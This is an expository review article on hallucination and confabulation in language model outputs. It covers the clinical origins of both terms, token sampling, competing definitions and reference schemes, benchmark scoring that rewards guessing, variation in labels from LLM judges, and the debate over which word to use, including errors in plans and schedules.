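# Hallucination and confabulation in language model outputs: definitions, tests and faulty plans

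## Where the two words come from

A language model is a computer program that produces text by continuing the text it is given. Language models power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, as well as assistants that write code, plan trips and draw up timetables. Their output is usually fluent but sometimes false. For example, a chatbot may cite a book that doesn't exist or schedule one person for two meetings at the same time. Researchers call such errors hallucinations, though some prefer "confabulations" and many use the two words interchangeably. Both words come from medicine, where they have distinct meanings.

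### The clinical meanings

In medicine, a hallucination is a perception without an external stimulus, such as seeing, hearing or feeling something that isn't there. According to *Neuropsychiatric symptoms in brain diseases*, the psychiatrist Esquirol brought the word into his field from a Latin verb meaning to deceive or to err. His definition required the patient to have "a thorough conviction" of the sensation. An illusion is a misperception of a real object. In Blom's classification, which *Visual Hallucinations in Serotonergic Psychedelics and Lewy Body Diseases* follows, someone who sees a person sitting in an empty chair is hallucinating, while someone who mistakes the chair for a crouching person is having an illusion.

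Confabulation is a fault of memory. The patient produces a false memory without intending to deceive, and often with a strong feeling of being right that survives contrary evidence, according to *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury*. *Stranger than Fiction*, a paper on confabulation in everyday life, describes a patient called Henry, whose frontal brain damage impairs his memory. Henry correctly reports that he is married and has four children. Asked how long he has been married, he says four months, when it has been thirty years. Asked how he came to have four children in four months, he says they are adopted, which is also untrue. He is sincere both times. The second answer is a new invention that reconciles the first with his having four children, and it would be a reasonable inference if the first were true.

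Clinicians classify confabulations by what triggers them. A provoked confabulation answers a direct question, as Henry's did, and a spontaneous one comes without any outside prompt, in the wording of *Confabulations in Cases of Dementia*. The distinction goes back at least to 1901, when Bonhoeffer separated dream-like spontaneous confabulations from a "confabulation of embarrassment" that covers a gap in memory. *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation* traces it from him to Kopelman, who introduced the present terms. Some cases fit neither kind, according to *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness*. A chatbot produces nearly everything in reply to a prompt, so the provoked kind is the closer model for anyone who applies the word to chatbots.

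*A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation* disputes even the requirement that a confabulation be false, arguing that some confabulations represent the past accurately. A patient who fills a gap in memory with a plausible guess will sometimes guess right without having any better basis for the guess.

### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are whole words if the words are common and fragments of words otherwise. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around the model then picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the result. It repeats this until it picks a token that marks the end. A two-hundred-word answer takes a few hundred rounds. Earlier tokens remain unchanged, though the model can write a correction later in the text.

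Picking the token is called sampling. The simplest rule, greedy decoding, takes the most probable token every time. Most chatbots instead draw at random, so that a token with a probability of 10% comes up in about one draw out of ten. A setting called temperature adjusts the odds before the draw. If the model gives token *i* the probability *p<sub>i</sub>*, then at temperature *T* the software uses

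$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

At *T* = 1 nothing changes. A lower temperature favours the tokens that were already likely, and as *T* approaches zero the rule turns into greedy decoding. A higher temperature evens out the odds. The random seed is the number that starts the computer's random number generator. With the same seed, prompt and settings the draws should come out the same, and with a different seed the model may give a different answer to the same question. (In practice small differences in how the hardware does its arithmetic can spoil an exact repeat.)

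The Stanford NLP Group's *Maximum Likelihood Decoding with RNNs* gives a toy example in which a person repeatedly answers the question "What day of the week is it?" over several months. They say "I don't know" 30% of the time and name each of the seven days 10% of the time. A small neural network trained on these answers will learn the eight probabilities with high precision. Greedy decoding then gives "I don't know" every time, because it is the most probable answer. Random sampling at temperature 1 reproduces the original mix. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability before rescaling, which raises "I don't know" to about 56% and lowers each day to about 6%. At temperature 2, "I don't know" falls to about 20%.

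Now suppose the network answers "Tuesday". The person who supplied the training data named a day only when they knew it. The network receives only the question, which is the same every day, so "Tuesday" is right about one time in seven, and it is just as well formed when it is wrong. Lowering the temperature reduces the wrong answers here, but only because "I don't know" was the most common reply. If the person had said "I don't know" 5% of the time, a lower temperature would have made that reply even rarer, and the network would almost always have named a day, usually the wrong one.

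A large language model draws on far more information than this, but its training starts from the same task. Developers train it to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, and a prediction scores well if it matches the token that actually came next. Grammar, tone and the layout of a citation recur millions of times in that text, while the publication year of an obscure book may appear once or never. The model therefore learns the form of a citation much more reliably than it learns any particular citation. *Discrete approach to machine learning* (2025) proposes an architecture without next-token prediction, so it is not a neutral source, but it fairly concludes that a convincing false answer can be more probable than an admission of ignorance.

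In later stages of training, developers reward correct answers and, to some extent, admissions of ignorance. Many current systems also search the web or run a calculation before they answer. These measures make false output rarer, but the model still generates text in the same loop, which has no step that compares the finished sentence with the world unless a developer has added one.

### From enlarged faces to false statements

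Long before anyone applied "hallucination" to chatbots, computer vision researchers used the word for something desirable. Mjolsness (1986), in *Neural Networks, Pattern Recognition, and Fingerprint Hallucination*, set out to remove noise, such as the holes that sweat pores leave in the ridges, from fingerprint images. In the first stage, which he called hallucination, a neural network produced clean, fingerprint-like patterns from random input. The second stage was to adjust the network so that it would turn a noisy real print into a similar clean one.

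Baker and Kanade's *Hallucinating Faces* (2000) dealt with surveillance pictures, in which faces are often too small to recognise. Their algorithm learned regularities of frontal face images and used them to enlarge a face four to eight times in each direction. "The additional pixels are, in effect, hallucinated," they wrote. In *Limits on Super-Resolution and How to Break Them* (2002), they tried the approach on faces and printed Roman text and got significantly better results than existing reconstruction methods. People now complain that language models do something similar, supplying likely detail where the input has none, although a person enlarging a photograph has asked for a guess.

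The unfavourable sense developed around systems that generate text. Karpathy (2015), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained a network to write one character at a time and used the word for a web link in its output that led nowhere. Translation researchers observed the problem before they called it hallucination. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) reports that early comparisons of neural translation systems with their statistical predecessors found that the neural ones tended to "sacrifice adequacy for the sake of fluency", especially on kinds of text that were missing from their training.

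Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018), in *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, then used "hallucination" for translations "completely untethered from the source material". They developed a method for deliberately producing such translations and found that many common variants of neural machine translation were susceptible. Adding altered examples to the training data made the failures significantly less frequent. Users are poorly placed to notice this error because the output reads well and they mostly ask for translations from languages they cannot read.

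Researchers next applied "hallucination" to summaries, where a single unsupported sentence could appear in an otherwise faithful text, unlike a translation that had nothing to do with its source. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives an invented example in which a news article reports that a company missed analysts' revenue expectations, but the summary states that the company exceeded them. Summarisation researchers also counted additions that the article neither supported nor contradicted, even if they were true, because the test was whether a statement came from the document.

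Once chatbots began answering questions without a source document, there was often nothing for an answer to be unfaithful to, and the term "hallucination" spread to false statements in general. Liu and colleagues give another example, an answer that says Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, which Jon Fosse won. Their history starts with translation and leaves out the earlier work in computer vision, but it covers the term's later spread well, up to its use for software agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. Researchers have begun to count an agent's action as a hallucination if it does not fit the instructions, the agent's own record of what it has done, or the state of its surroundings.

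The older senses stayed in use as newer ones appeared. For *AI Hallucinations*, Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024) searched fourteen databases for work published between January 2013 and October 2023. Of 3,753 records, 333 defined "hallucination", and they concluded that no consistent definition existed. Even within translation, one group described hallucinations as "fluent but irrelevant" and another as "abnormal and unrelated". They found hardly any definitions from outside computer science before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, after which medicine and other fields began producing their own. This variation is a reason to ask what someone means by the word before arguing over whether it applies.

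The unfavourable sense is now also used in image enlargement, the field where the favourable one began. *Hallucination Score* (2025) addresses the same task as Baker and Kanade but treats hallucination as a defect to measure, defining it as content that looks wrong when compared with the small input image and the true high-resolution one.

### When "confabulation" joined it

"Confabulation" also had an earlier career in computing. In 2005 Robert Hecht-Nielsen used it for a method of inference in which a network selects the concept most to be expected in a given context, and he did not mean an error. The present use dates from the spring of 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared. The technology journalist Benj Edwards proposed it as a more accurate word than hallucination, because it suggests filling a gap without meaning to deceive. Undark's *ChatGPT Isn't Hallucinating. It's Bullshitting*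 (2023) made a similar case that April. A language model has no senses to malfunction, the article argued, but it does have gaps in its training data and produces text that papers over them. (As the title suggests, the article went on to find fault with both words.)

The newer word, "confabulation", caught on without replacing "hallucination". *Confabulation* (2024) describes it as a preferred alternative in public debate, partly because it doesn't suggest that a language model perceives things, and adds that research papers still commonly use the two words interchangeably. This does little harm when the error is an invented book, but it is more of a problem when the error is in a plan, which may contain no false sentence.

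### Plans, schedules and well-formed tables

Structured output is output in a fixed form, such as a table, a list of actions or a JSON record (a set of labelled fields that other software can read). An everyday example is a shopping list with columns for item and quantity. A plan is a series of actions meant to lead from a starting situation to a goal. A plan for making pasta might be to boil the water, cook the pasta, drain it and add the sauce. A schedule, such as a school timetable, assigns times to tasks, and often people or rooms as well.

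A constraint is a condition that a plan or schedule must meet. A hard constraint is one that no acceptable answer may break, such as the rule that a teacher cannot take two classes at once. A soft constraint expresses a preference, such as the same teacher's wish to have Friday afternoons free. A precondition is something that must be true before anyone can carry out a particular action. For example, you need to have the key with you to unlock the front door.

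Suppose that two people ask a chatbot to arrange their Saturday errands, and it produces this:

| Time | Errand | Person |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00–9:30 | Return library books | Ana |
| 9:15–9:45 | Collect prescription from pharmacy | Ana |
| 10:00–10:30 | Post parcel | Ben |
| 11:00–11:30 | Pack parcel | Ana |

The table passes any format check, which tests only whether the output has the required form. Every row has three cells, the times are real times and the names belong to the right people. The table fails a validity check, which tests whether the output satisfies every constraint. Ana has to be at the library and the pharmacy at once between 9:15 and 9:30. Ben posts the parcel half an hour before Ana starts packing it, so his errand lacks its precondition. The plan may also have a fault that can't be detected from the table alone. If the pharmacy opens at ten on Saturdays, Ana's second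 errand is impossible even after someone fixes the overlap.

Token-by-token generation makes this sort of result easy to understand. A table's layout is very regular, and "9:15" is a likely entry in a column of morning times. But whether Ana is free at 9:15 depends on another row, and whether the pharmacy is open depends on a fact that may not be in the conversation. Strong models often get such dependencies right, particularly when they work through the problem before writing the table. Developers can also enforce the layout by having the software block any token that would break it. This guarantees three cells in every row but doesn't prevent the plan from putting Ana in two places at once.

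## Deciding whether an output is a hallucination

Whether an output counts as a hallucination depends on the reference researchers check it against, such as a source document or the facts of the world, and on whether they still count a wrong answer that comes with a warning that it may be wrong. Researchers make both choices differently, so an output that counts as a hallucination in one paper can count as correct in another.

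### Choosing the reference

The older of two common schemes comes from summarisation and similar tasks, where the reference is a source text. A hallucination is intrinsic if it contradicts the source and extrinsic if it adds something that nobody can verify from the source. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an intrinsic example, in which an article reports that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019 and the summary says the agency rejected it. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an extrinsic one, in which the summary of an article about Paris adds that the city has the largest rainforest in Europe. Nothing in the article contradicts this, so a reader needs outside knowledge to see that it is false. A true addition is also extrinsic, for example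 if the vaccine article didn't name the manufacturer and the summary correctly added that it was Merck.

This scheme doesn't fit chatbot answers that have no source text, so Huang, Yu and colleagues (2024) proposed a different division in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*. A factuality hallucination conflicts with real-world facts or isn't supported by them, as when a model credits Thomas Edison instead of Alexander Graham Bell with the first practical telephone. A faithfulness hallucination departs from what the user supplied or from the rest of the answer. In their example, a passage puts the source of the Nile in the Great Lakes region of central Africa, but the model's summary puts it in the region's mountain ranges.

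Huang and colleagues count a wide range of errors as failures of faithfulness. One example is a model that reaches 2*x* = 8 and then concludes that *x* = 3, which is a reasoning error. Another is a model that is asked to translate "What is the capital of France?" into Spanish and instead answers, in English, that the capital is Paris. That answer is true, and many people would call it a failure to follow instructions rather than a hallucination.

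The two schemes cut across each other. As *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) notes, a factuality hallucination may be intrinsic or extrinsic. Some outputs also count as hallucinations of one kind and have no counterpart in the other scheme:

| Output | Older scheme | Newer scheme |
|---|---|---|
| A summary in which the FDA rejected the vaccine | Intrinsic | Factuality and faithfulness |
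| A summary that adds the correct manufacturer | Extrinsic | Faithfulness, if an unsupported addition counts as a departure from the source |
| A summary that silently corrects a wrong date in the article | Intrinsic | Faithfulness only |
| "Edison developed the first practical telephone", with no source text | Neither, as there is no source | Factuality |

The "if" in the second row is hard to remove. Huang and colleagues describe this kind of faithfulness error as a conflict with the context, and a correct addition doesn't conflict with the context. But they also apply the label to a model that adds an assumption, that a nurse is a woman, when the text doesn't give the nurse's gender.

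*The Map of Misbelief* (2025) objects that the newer scheme confuses the source of an error (misreading the input or lacking knowledge) with the standard used to judge it (consistency or truth). The paper keeps "intrinsic" for outputs that contradict the input and redefines "extrinsic" as not grounded in the model's training data. HalluLens, a 2025 benchmark, also uses "extrinsic" this way. Under this definition, the fact added in the summary that names Merck is no longer extrinsic, because it is almost certainly in the training data of any large model.

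People outside the company that built a model can rarely search its training data, so they need a stand-in for it. *The Map of Misbelief* assumes that the model has seen all of Wikipedia and counts a wrong answer about anything Wikipedia covers as a hallucination. HalluLens also ties its three extrinsic tasks to Wikipedia, according to *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026).

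*Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) counts even a correct statement as a hallucination if no training text supports it, because it considers the model's reasoning to have failed. This resembles the argument that a patient's lucky guess can still be a confabulation. An awkward result is that a model may be hallucinating when it correctly works out something new, depending on how strictly one reads "supports".

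Some researchers would take factuality out of the definition of hallucination. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* adopts a distinction, which it credits to Augenstein and colleagues, between factuality, which is judged against an outside authority, and hallucination, which is judged only against the evidence the model was supposed to use. On this view, a summary that faithfully repeats an article's mistake is unfactual but not a hallucination.

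### A rule that leaves the reference open

Liu and colleagues try to fold these definitions into one. They published their framework in December 2025 and revised it in June 2026. Instead of choosing a reference for everyone, they ask whoever uses the word to specify four things:

- **The reference world**, *W*, is the standard of truth. Formally it consists of the possible states of the world, the possible histories of the interaction (instructions, dialogue, logs) and the rules for which combinations can occur. In practice it can be a document, a database, a web page or a chess position with the rules of chess.
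- **The view function**, *V*, picks out the part of that world that is relevant to the input *x* and available to the model.
- **The conflict policy**, *P*, settles which source wins when two disagree.
- **The truth function**, *T*, uses all this to mark each individual claim *c* as true, false or unknown.

If *C*(*y*) is the set of claims that a user can observe in the output *y*, the rule is

$$y \text{ hallucinates} \iff \text{there is a } c \in C(y) \text{ with } T_{W,P}(x,c) = \text{false}$$

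One false claim is enough, however many true ones surround it.

Liu and colleagues open their paper with a case on which researchers would disagree. A model receives the passage "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and the question of where Holmes lives. It answers that Holmes is a fictional character and has no real address. That answer makes two claims, and the rule gives a different verdict under each of two references:

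| Claim | Reference: the passage, which overrides outside knowledge | Reference: the real world |
|---|---|---|
| Holmes is a fictional character | Unknown | True |
| Holmes has no real address | False | True |
| **Verdict** | Hallucination | No hallucination |

If the model had answered "221B Baker Street", the verdicts would swap. That answer is true according to the passage but, taken literally, false in the real world, because no such man lived there. The table also depends on how one reads the second claim. Someone who takes "no real address" as a remark about the world outside the story would mark it unknown under the passage, and it would no longer count as a hallucination. Liu and colleagues let the designer of each test decide how to split an answer into claims.

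The conflict policy matters most when the user and the documents disagree. In another example from Liu and colleagues, a user writes that Freedonia lies on the east coast above New York and asks for its capital. The system retrieves an encyclopedia entry that says Freedonia is a fictional country from a 1933 Marx Brothers film and has no real capital. The model answers that the capital is Freedstadt and that two million people live in Freedonia. Liu and colleagues rank the retrieved entry above the user's premise, so the capital is false and the answer is a hallucination. A novelist who had asked for help with an imaginary country would want the user's premise ranked first, and under that policy the name "Freedstadt" would not count as a contradiction.

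Liu and colleagues mark Freedonia's population as unknown, and under their rule an unknown claim does not make an output a hallucination. This is hard to reconcile with their aim of covering all earlier definitions, because an extrinsic hallucination, in the older sense, is a claim that the source leaves unknown. A user of the framework can recover the older verdict by adding a rule that the document is complete and that anything missing from it is false. The rules in their summarisation example describe the article as complete, but this could mean only that the reader needs nothing else, in which case the correct addition of Merck remains unknown. Anyone who applies the framework to a summary, or to a plan that contains a detail the user never gave, therefore has to specify whether claims missing from the source count as false or unknown.

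A false claim can be a hallucination even when the model's view is limited. In the Nobel Prize example, the view contains only the question, but the answer is still a hallucination because the official record contradicts it. The view is more useful for deciding how to fix the error. Letting a model search documents widens its view, which helps when the answer is a fact that someone has written down. It helps much less when the model has to infer the answer, such as whether birds could still fly if gravity doubled.

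Liu and colleagues argue that their framework is more general than an answer key, which is the special case in which the world never changes. In a text adventure game, whether the player can see an object may depend on whether they picked up a lamp three moves ago. In chess, "White can capture the queen in one move" is true or false depending on whether a pawn stands in the way. A program that tracks the board can label such claims automatically. No complete reference exists for open questions about the real world, so Liu and colleagues recommend a fixed, dated substitute, such as a snapshot of Wikipedia. The label then records whether an output agrees with the snapshot, which may itself be wrong.

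### Whether the error must be confident

OpenAI's blog post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucination in two ways within a few paragraphs. One definition is that a model "confidently generates an answer that isn't true". The other is "plausible but false statements", with no mention of confidence. A wrong answer such as "I'm not sure, but maybe 1932" is a hallucination under the second definition but not the first.

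*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) argues that an error should count as a hallucination only if it is confident. Older definitions required errors to be plausible or fluent, but current models write almost everything fluently, so that condition excludes almost nothing. A confident error is also more dangerous than one that comes with a warning, because the reader has no cue to check it. The paper calls an answer confident if it does not explicitly express uncertainty. This test relies on the answer's wording, so it can be applied without access to the model's internal probabilities.

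Liu and colleagues' framework gives a similar result for most hedged answers, although it does not require confidence. They treat "X is true" and "X is likely true" as different claims, and the second falls outside their definition unless the model states something checkable, such as a 70% probability.

If only confident errors count as hallucinations, a model that answered "I don't know" to every question would never hallucinate, but it would be useless. A low hallucination rate therefore means little without the share of questions that the model answered. The confidence requirement also excludes few errors in structured output. A timetable cell that contains "9:15" leaves no space for "perhaps", so every wrong entry counts as confident unless the model adds a note expressing doubt.

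*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why models state guesses as facts. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for the day and month of Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since his birthday is in the autumn.

Their explanation starts with the first stage of training. They compare writing correct statements with an easier task, which is to look at a statement and decide whether it is valid. Imagine a test for the easier task in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors. If the model's own probabilities would misclassify a fraction err<sub>iiv</sub> of them, then the rate at which it generates errors satisfies

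$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal V|}{|\mathcal E|} - \delta$$

Here |𝒱| and |ℰ| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements. There are 364 wrong dates for every right birthday, so the ratio of |𝒱| to |ℰ| is tiny. The term *δ* measures a kind of miscalibration, a mismatch between the model's probabilities and actual frequencies, and the paper argues that the first stage of training keeps it small. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot tell a valid one from an invalid one unless it has learned that particular fact. A related result is that if 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

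The result applies to a model that has had only the first stage of training, and even then only if the model is calibrated. A program that answers a fixed list of questions and otherwise replies "I don't know" makes no errors. Later training could make a chatbot behave more like that program. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests instead encourage guessing, because they give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p*, which is above zero even when *p* is 1/365. Of ten popular benchmarks that they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, though its scoring guide suggested that such a reply might score below a fair answer containing a hallucination.

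They propose that each test state a confidence threshold *t* and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. The expected score of a guess is then

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points, and a model should answer only if it is more than 90% sure.

OpenAI illustrates the problem with two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

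| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No specific answer | 52% | 1% |

o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than the other model, but it is wrong almost three times as often. If one point were deducted for each wrong answer, o4-mini would score −51 per hundred questions and the other model −4. An accuracy ranking can therefore hide a large difference in hallucination, though this comparison can't show that such rankings caused the difference, since the two models differ in many other ways.

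Liu and colleagues accept that models should abstain when they are uncertain, but argue that calibration is only part of the problem. They describe an agent whose internal picture of a web page is missing the "Submit" button. A well-calibrated agent might report that it is unsure how to complete the form, which would avoid a false statement. But the form would remain unsubmitted because the agent's picture of the page would still be wrong.

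This is a good point about repairs, but it does not refute Kalai and colleagues' explanation of confident errors. Both groups would agree that the cautious agent has not hallucinated. The reply also exposes a gap in Liu and colleagues' framework. They want to reserve "hallucination" for errors that come from a wrong picture of the world, so they exclude planning mistakes made with a correct picture and cases in which training has taught an uncertain model to sound sure. Their formal rule, however, depends only on the claims in the output. An invented birthday is false and therefore counts as a hallucination under the rule, whether the model had a wrong belief or was guessing to score points.

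Actual usage is less tidy than either position. Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025, all of them about text and all with "hallucination" in the title. They sorted the papers by definition:

| What the paper counts as a hallucination | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Any factual error, however confident | 40% |
| A confident error | 35% |
| Output unfaithful to a source or context | 21% |
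| Output that contradicts itself | 4% |

The 35% may be too high, since the authors sometimes describe this group as papers about "confident or plausible" errors. Only 23% of the papers treated detecting hallucinations as a different task from estimating a model's uncertainty.

Kim and colleagues also surveyed 24 first authors of hallucination papers before showing them any of their own ideas. Twenty-three thought that hallucination should be kept apart from uncertainty, but only four had done so in their own work. The question covered both uncertainty that a model expresses in words and uncertainty that researchers estimate from its behaviour, so it does not isolate the case of a hedged answer. Twenty-four people is also a small sample. Still, the gap between 23 and four is wide, and it fits the audit. (Kim and colleagues go on to divide confident errors by whether rewording the question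 corrects them.)

### How far the labels move

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, measured how changing the definition of hallucination affects the labels given to the same outputs. To test hallucination detectors, researchers often have a model answer a set of questions, then use an automatic method to label the hallucinations by comparing the model's answers with short reference answers. This method can mislabel an answer that contains more than the reference does.

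The study compares two criteria. Under reference faithfulness, an answer is a hallucination if it contains any claim that the reference does not support. Under factual correctness, it is a hallucination only if a claim contradicts the reference or contains a specific, checkable detail that is false. Suppose the question is the capital of France and the reference is "Paris". "Lyon" fails both criteria, and "Paris, founded in 1887" also fails both because the date is invented. "I am not sure" passes both because it makes no claim about the capital. The criteria give different results when an answer adds correct detail. If the question is the colour of a clear sky and the reference is "Blue", then "Blue, specifically a shade known as cerulean" fails reference faithfulness but passes factual correctness.

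The researchers drew 300 questions from three public datasets, which covered trivia, questions that need several facts, and common misconceptions. Three small open models answered each one, giving 900 answers. A human annotator labelled them all for factual correctness, looking things up when the reference was not enough, and found 401 hallucinations. A second annotator independently labelled 300 of the answers and agreed on 90.3% of them. Seven language models then acted as judges, each working through the 900 answers under instructions for one criterion and then the other. Adding up the results for three of the judges gives these totals:

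| Judge | Flagged under faithfulness instructions | Flagged under factual-correctness instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 778, including 381 false alarms | 430, including 76 false alarms |
| GPT-5-mini | 641, including 255 false alarms | 393, including 58 false alarms |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 442, including 84 false alarms | 397, including 54 false alarms |

A false alarm here is an answer that the judge flagged and the human annotator passed. With GPT-5.4 as judge, the same 900 answers have a hallucination rate of 86% or 48%, depending on the instructions. With Claude Opus 4.7, the rate barely changed. The faithfulness instructions told judges to flag any unsupported claim and to use no outside knowledge, so GPT-5.4 arguably followed them more literally. The paper does not identify why the judges differed. Llama-3-8B, a weaker judge, made the opposite error under the factual-correctness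 instructions, missing 117 of the 153 hallucinations the annotator found in one model's answers.

The two sets of instructions also differed in length and layout, which might have explained the change. Valjakka and colleagues therefore wrote a short and a structured version for each criterion and ran all four with GPT-5-mini. The criterion accounted for most of the change. Switching only the criterion changed 29.6% of the labels in the short version and 34.2% in the structured one, while switching only the layout changed 4.3% under factual correctness and 9.9% under faithfulness.

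To test whether correct elaborations caused the false alarms, they also removed the extra material from answers and judged the answers again under the faithfulness instructions. The false-alarm rate fell from 52.9% to 23.2%, with 45 false alarms disappearing and four new ones appearing. So elaborations explain much, but not all, of the excess.

Older automatic methods have the same problem, but worse. The researchers tried a model trained to decide whether one text follows from another, and at its standard setting it flagged 863 of the 900 answers. Counting overlapping words, which several published detector studies use to make their labels, tended to miss hallucinations instead.

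The exact percentages are specific to this set of answers, which were all in English and came from small models. More than a quarter of the answers were cut off by a length limit, and the judges agreed with the annotators less often on those. The annotators applied only the factual-correctness criterion, so a "false alarm" is a flag that was wrong by that standard alone. If the 900 outputs had been summaries for a reader who wanted nothing beyond the source, many of GPT-5.4's extra flags would have been correct.

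## Whether to call the error a confabulation

Physicians began objecting to "hallucination" within months of ChatGPT's release, and many of them prefer "confabulation". They object to what "hallucination" implies about the model, regardless of the standard used to judge an output wrong. "Confabulation" works well for an invented book, but less well when a model has all the information it needs and still gets the answer wrong, as can happen with plans and timetables.

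### The case for the word

Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) argue in *Hallucination or Confabulation?* that applying the psychiatric term "hallucination" to a language model implies that the model perceives things, meaning that it becomes conscious of a sensory input. They know of no evidence that any model does this. In their view, a model that produces a falsehood is making something up, not "seeing" something absent.

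A defender of "hallucination" could reply that a language model does have an input, the prompt, and could misread it without being conscious. *Confabulating instead of hallucinating in ChatGPT and generative AI errors* (2023) denies that misreading is the problem and attributes false text to the model's reliance on statistical relationships among words. This is plausible for the invented book, where nothing suggests that the model misread the question, but less so for a summary in which a regulator rejects a vaccine that the article says it approved. Vannacci (2026), in *Borrowing Carefully*, also holds that "hallucination" wrongly places the error in perception. He prefers "confabulation" and divides it into an ordinary and a delusional kind, with clinical settings in mind.

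The positive case is that "confabulation" describes what the model does. Sui and colleagues' *Confabulation* collects three definitions from earlier work, which in paraphrase are:

| Where the definition comes from | What counts as a confabulation |
|---|---|
| Clinical practice | A false memory that a patient produces without meaning to deceive |
| Language model research | Plausible-sounding words with which a model seems to fill gaps in its information |
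| Language model research that draws on clinical practice | Incorrect narrative details that the producer does not recognise as incorrect, reconstructed from existing knowledge, expectations and context |

These definitions overlap less than one might expect. The second still requires a gap, but it no longer requires a memory or the absence of deceit. The third, from Smith and colleagues, does not require a gap, but it does require a failure to recognise the mistake. Suppose a model invents a reference and, when the user asks, correctly replies that no such book exists. The second definition still covers the invention, but whether the third does depends on what "recognise" means for a program that generates one token at a time.

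Sui and colleagues call "confabulation" more neutral because it signals that nobody meant any harm and is more considerate of people with mental health disorders, though the letter they cite for this has "fabrications and falsifications" in its title. They add that healthy people also confabulate, since ordinary remembering involves some reconstruction. *Does ChatGPT really hallucinate?* reports an August 2023 letter to *JAMA Internal Medicine* by the psychiatrist Joseph Thornton, who thought the word "hallucination" further stigmatised people who have hallucinations. He thought "confabulation" fitted better because confabulations are usually logically constructed statements, and he gave the invented reference as an example.

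Doctors also already know the word "confabulation". *Black Box Warning* (2023), written for infectious disease specialists, says they will recognise these errors better by that name. In its example, GPT-3.5 was asked how to manage a patient with HIV and cryptococcal meningitis, a fungal infection around the brain, and produced a detailed, well-organised treatment plan. The plan recommended starting HIV drugs immediately, although a randomised trial had found that this raises mortality in such patients. It also recommended medication for raised pressure in the skull, where guidelines call for draining fluid. The plan might look sound to a non-specialist, but it isn't obvious that the model was filling a gap. Starting HIV treatment promptly is the usual advice, so the model may have applied a general rule to an exception.

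Smith and colleagues hope that the new term will also help people find remedies. Confabulation often accompanies damage to the right hemisphere of the brain. On the account they follow, the left hemisphere then dominates and judges things literally and overconfidently. They liken current models to an unchecked left hemisphere, and a human reviewer to the missing right one. Having a person review medical output is sensible, but the reasons for doing so don't depend on this analogy. They also suggest that the variability of model output likely explains its false details. This claim is weaker, because a model that always picks the most probable token has no such variability and can still be wrong every time.

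### Whether invented text reads more like a story

Sui and colleagues go further than the physicians and argue that confabulation can be valuable. They define it as an impulse to turn the available information into a self-consistent story, even when there isn't enough of it. If that is right, hallucinated text should resemble a story more than truthful text does, and they set out to measure this.

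They trained a classifier on Reddit posts that experts had labelled as stories or not. The probability it gives that a text is a story, from 0 to 1, is the text's "narrativity". They then scored replies from three collections of dialogue that mark which replies are hallucinated:

| Collection | Who wrote the hallucinated replies | Hallucinated | Partly hallucinated | Truthful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
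| FaithDial | People | 0.620 | 0.606 | 0.518 |
| BEGIN | People and older models | 0.658 | 0.612 | 0.561 |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT | 0.655 | – | 0.638 |

The hallucinated replies have the highest average narrativity in all three. A regression on the scores implies that a reply with a narrativity of 0 has a 59% chance of being labelled fully or partly hallucinated, and a reply with a narrativity of 1 has a 73% chance. Replies with higher narrativity also scored higher on an automatic measure of coherence, though narrativity accounted for almost none of the variation (a pseudo-*R*² of 0.004).

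This evidence only weakly supports a claim about language models. The largest difference is in FaithDial, where people wrote the replies. In HaluEval, the only collection in which a chatbot wrote all the hallucinated replies, the averages differ by 0.017. A quarter of HaluEval's truthful replies score above 0.768 and a quarter of its hallucinated ones score above 0.759, so at the upper end the truthful replies are slightly more story-like. Sui and colleagues do not claim that narrativity causes coherence, and they say they still need to test whether readers benefit from story-like falsehoods.

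Even a large difference would not settle which word to use, because a model can also tell a good story after misreading its source. The measure is also of little use for structured output, because an error such as two overlapping appointments in a timetable contains little narrative.

### Objections and rival words

"Confabulation" also comes from psychiatry, so it may have the same faults as the word it replaces. Teva Brender, the internist whose article had prompted Thornton's letter, made this point in a reply that *Does ChatGPT really hallucinate?* also reports. He agreed that people should abandon "hallucination" as stigmatising. But he noted that the definition of confabulation includes the phrase "without the intention of deceit", and argued that talk of intention implies goals and aims, which brings back the question of sentience.

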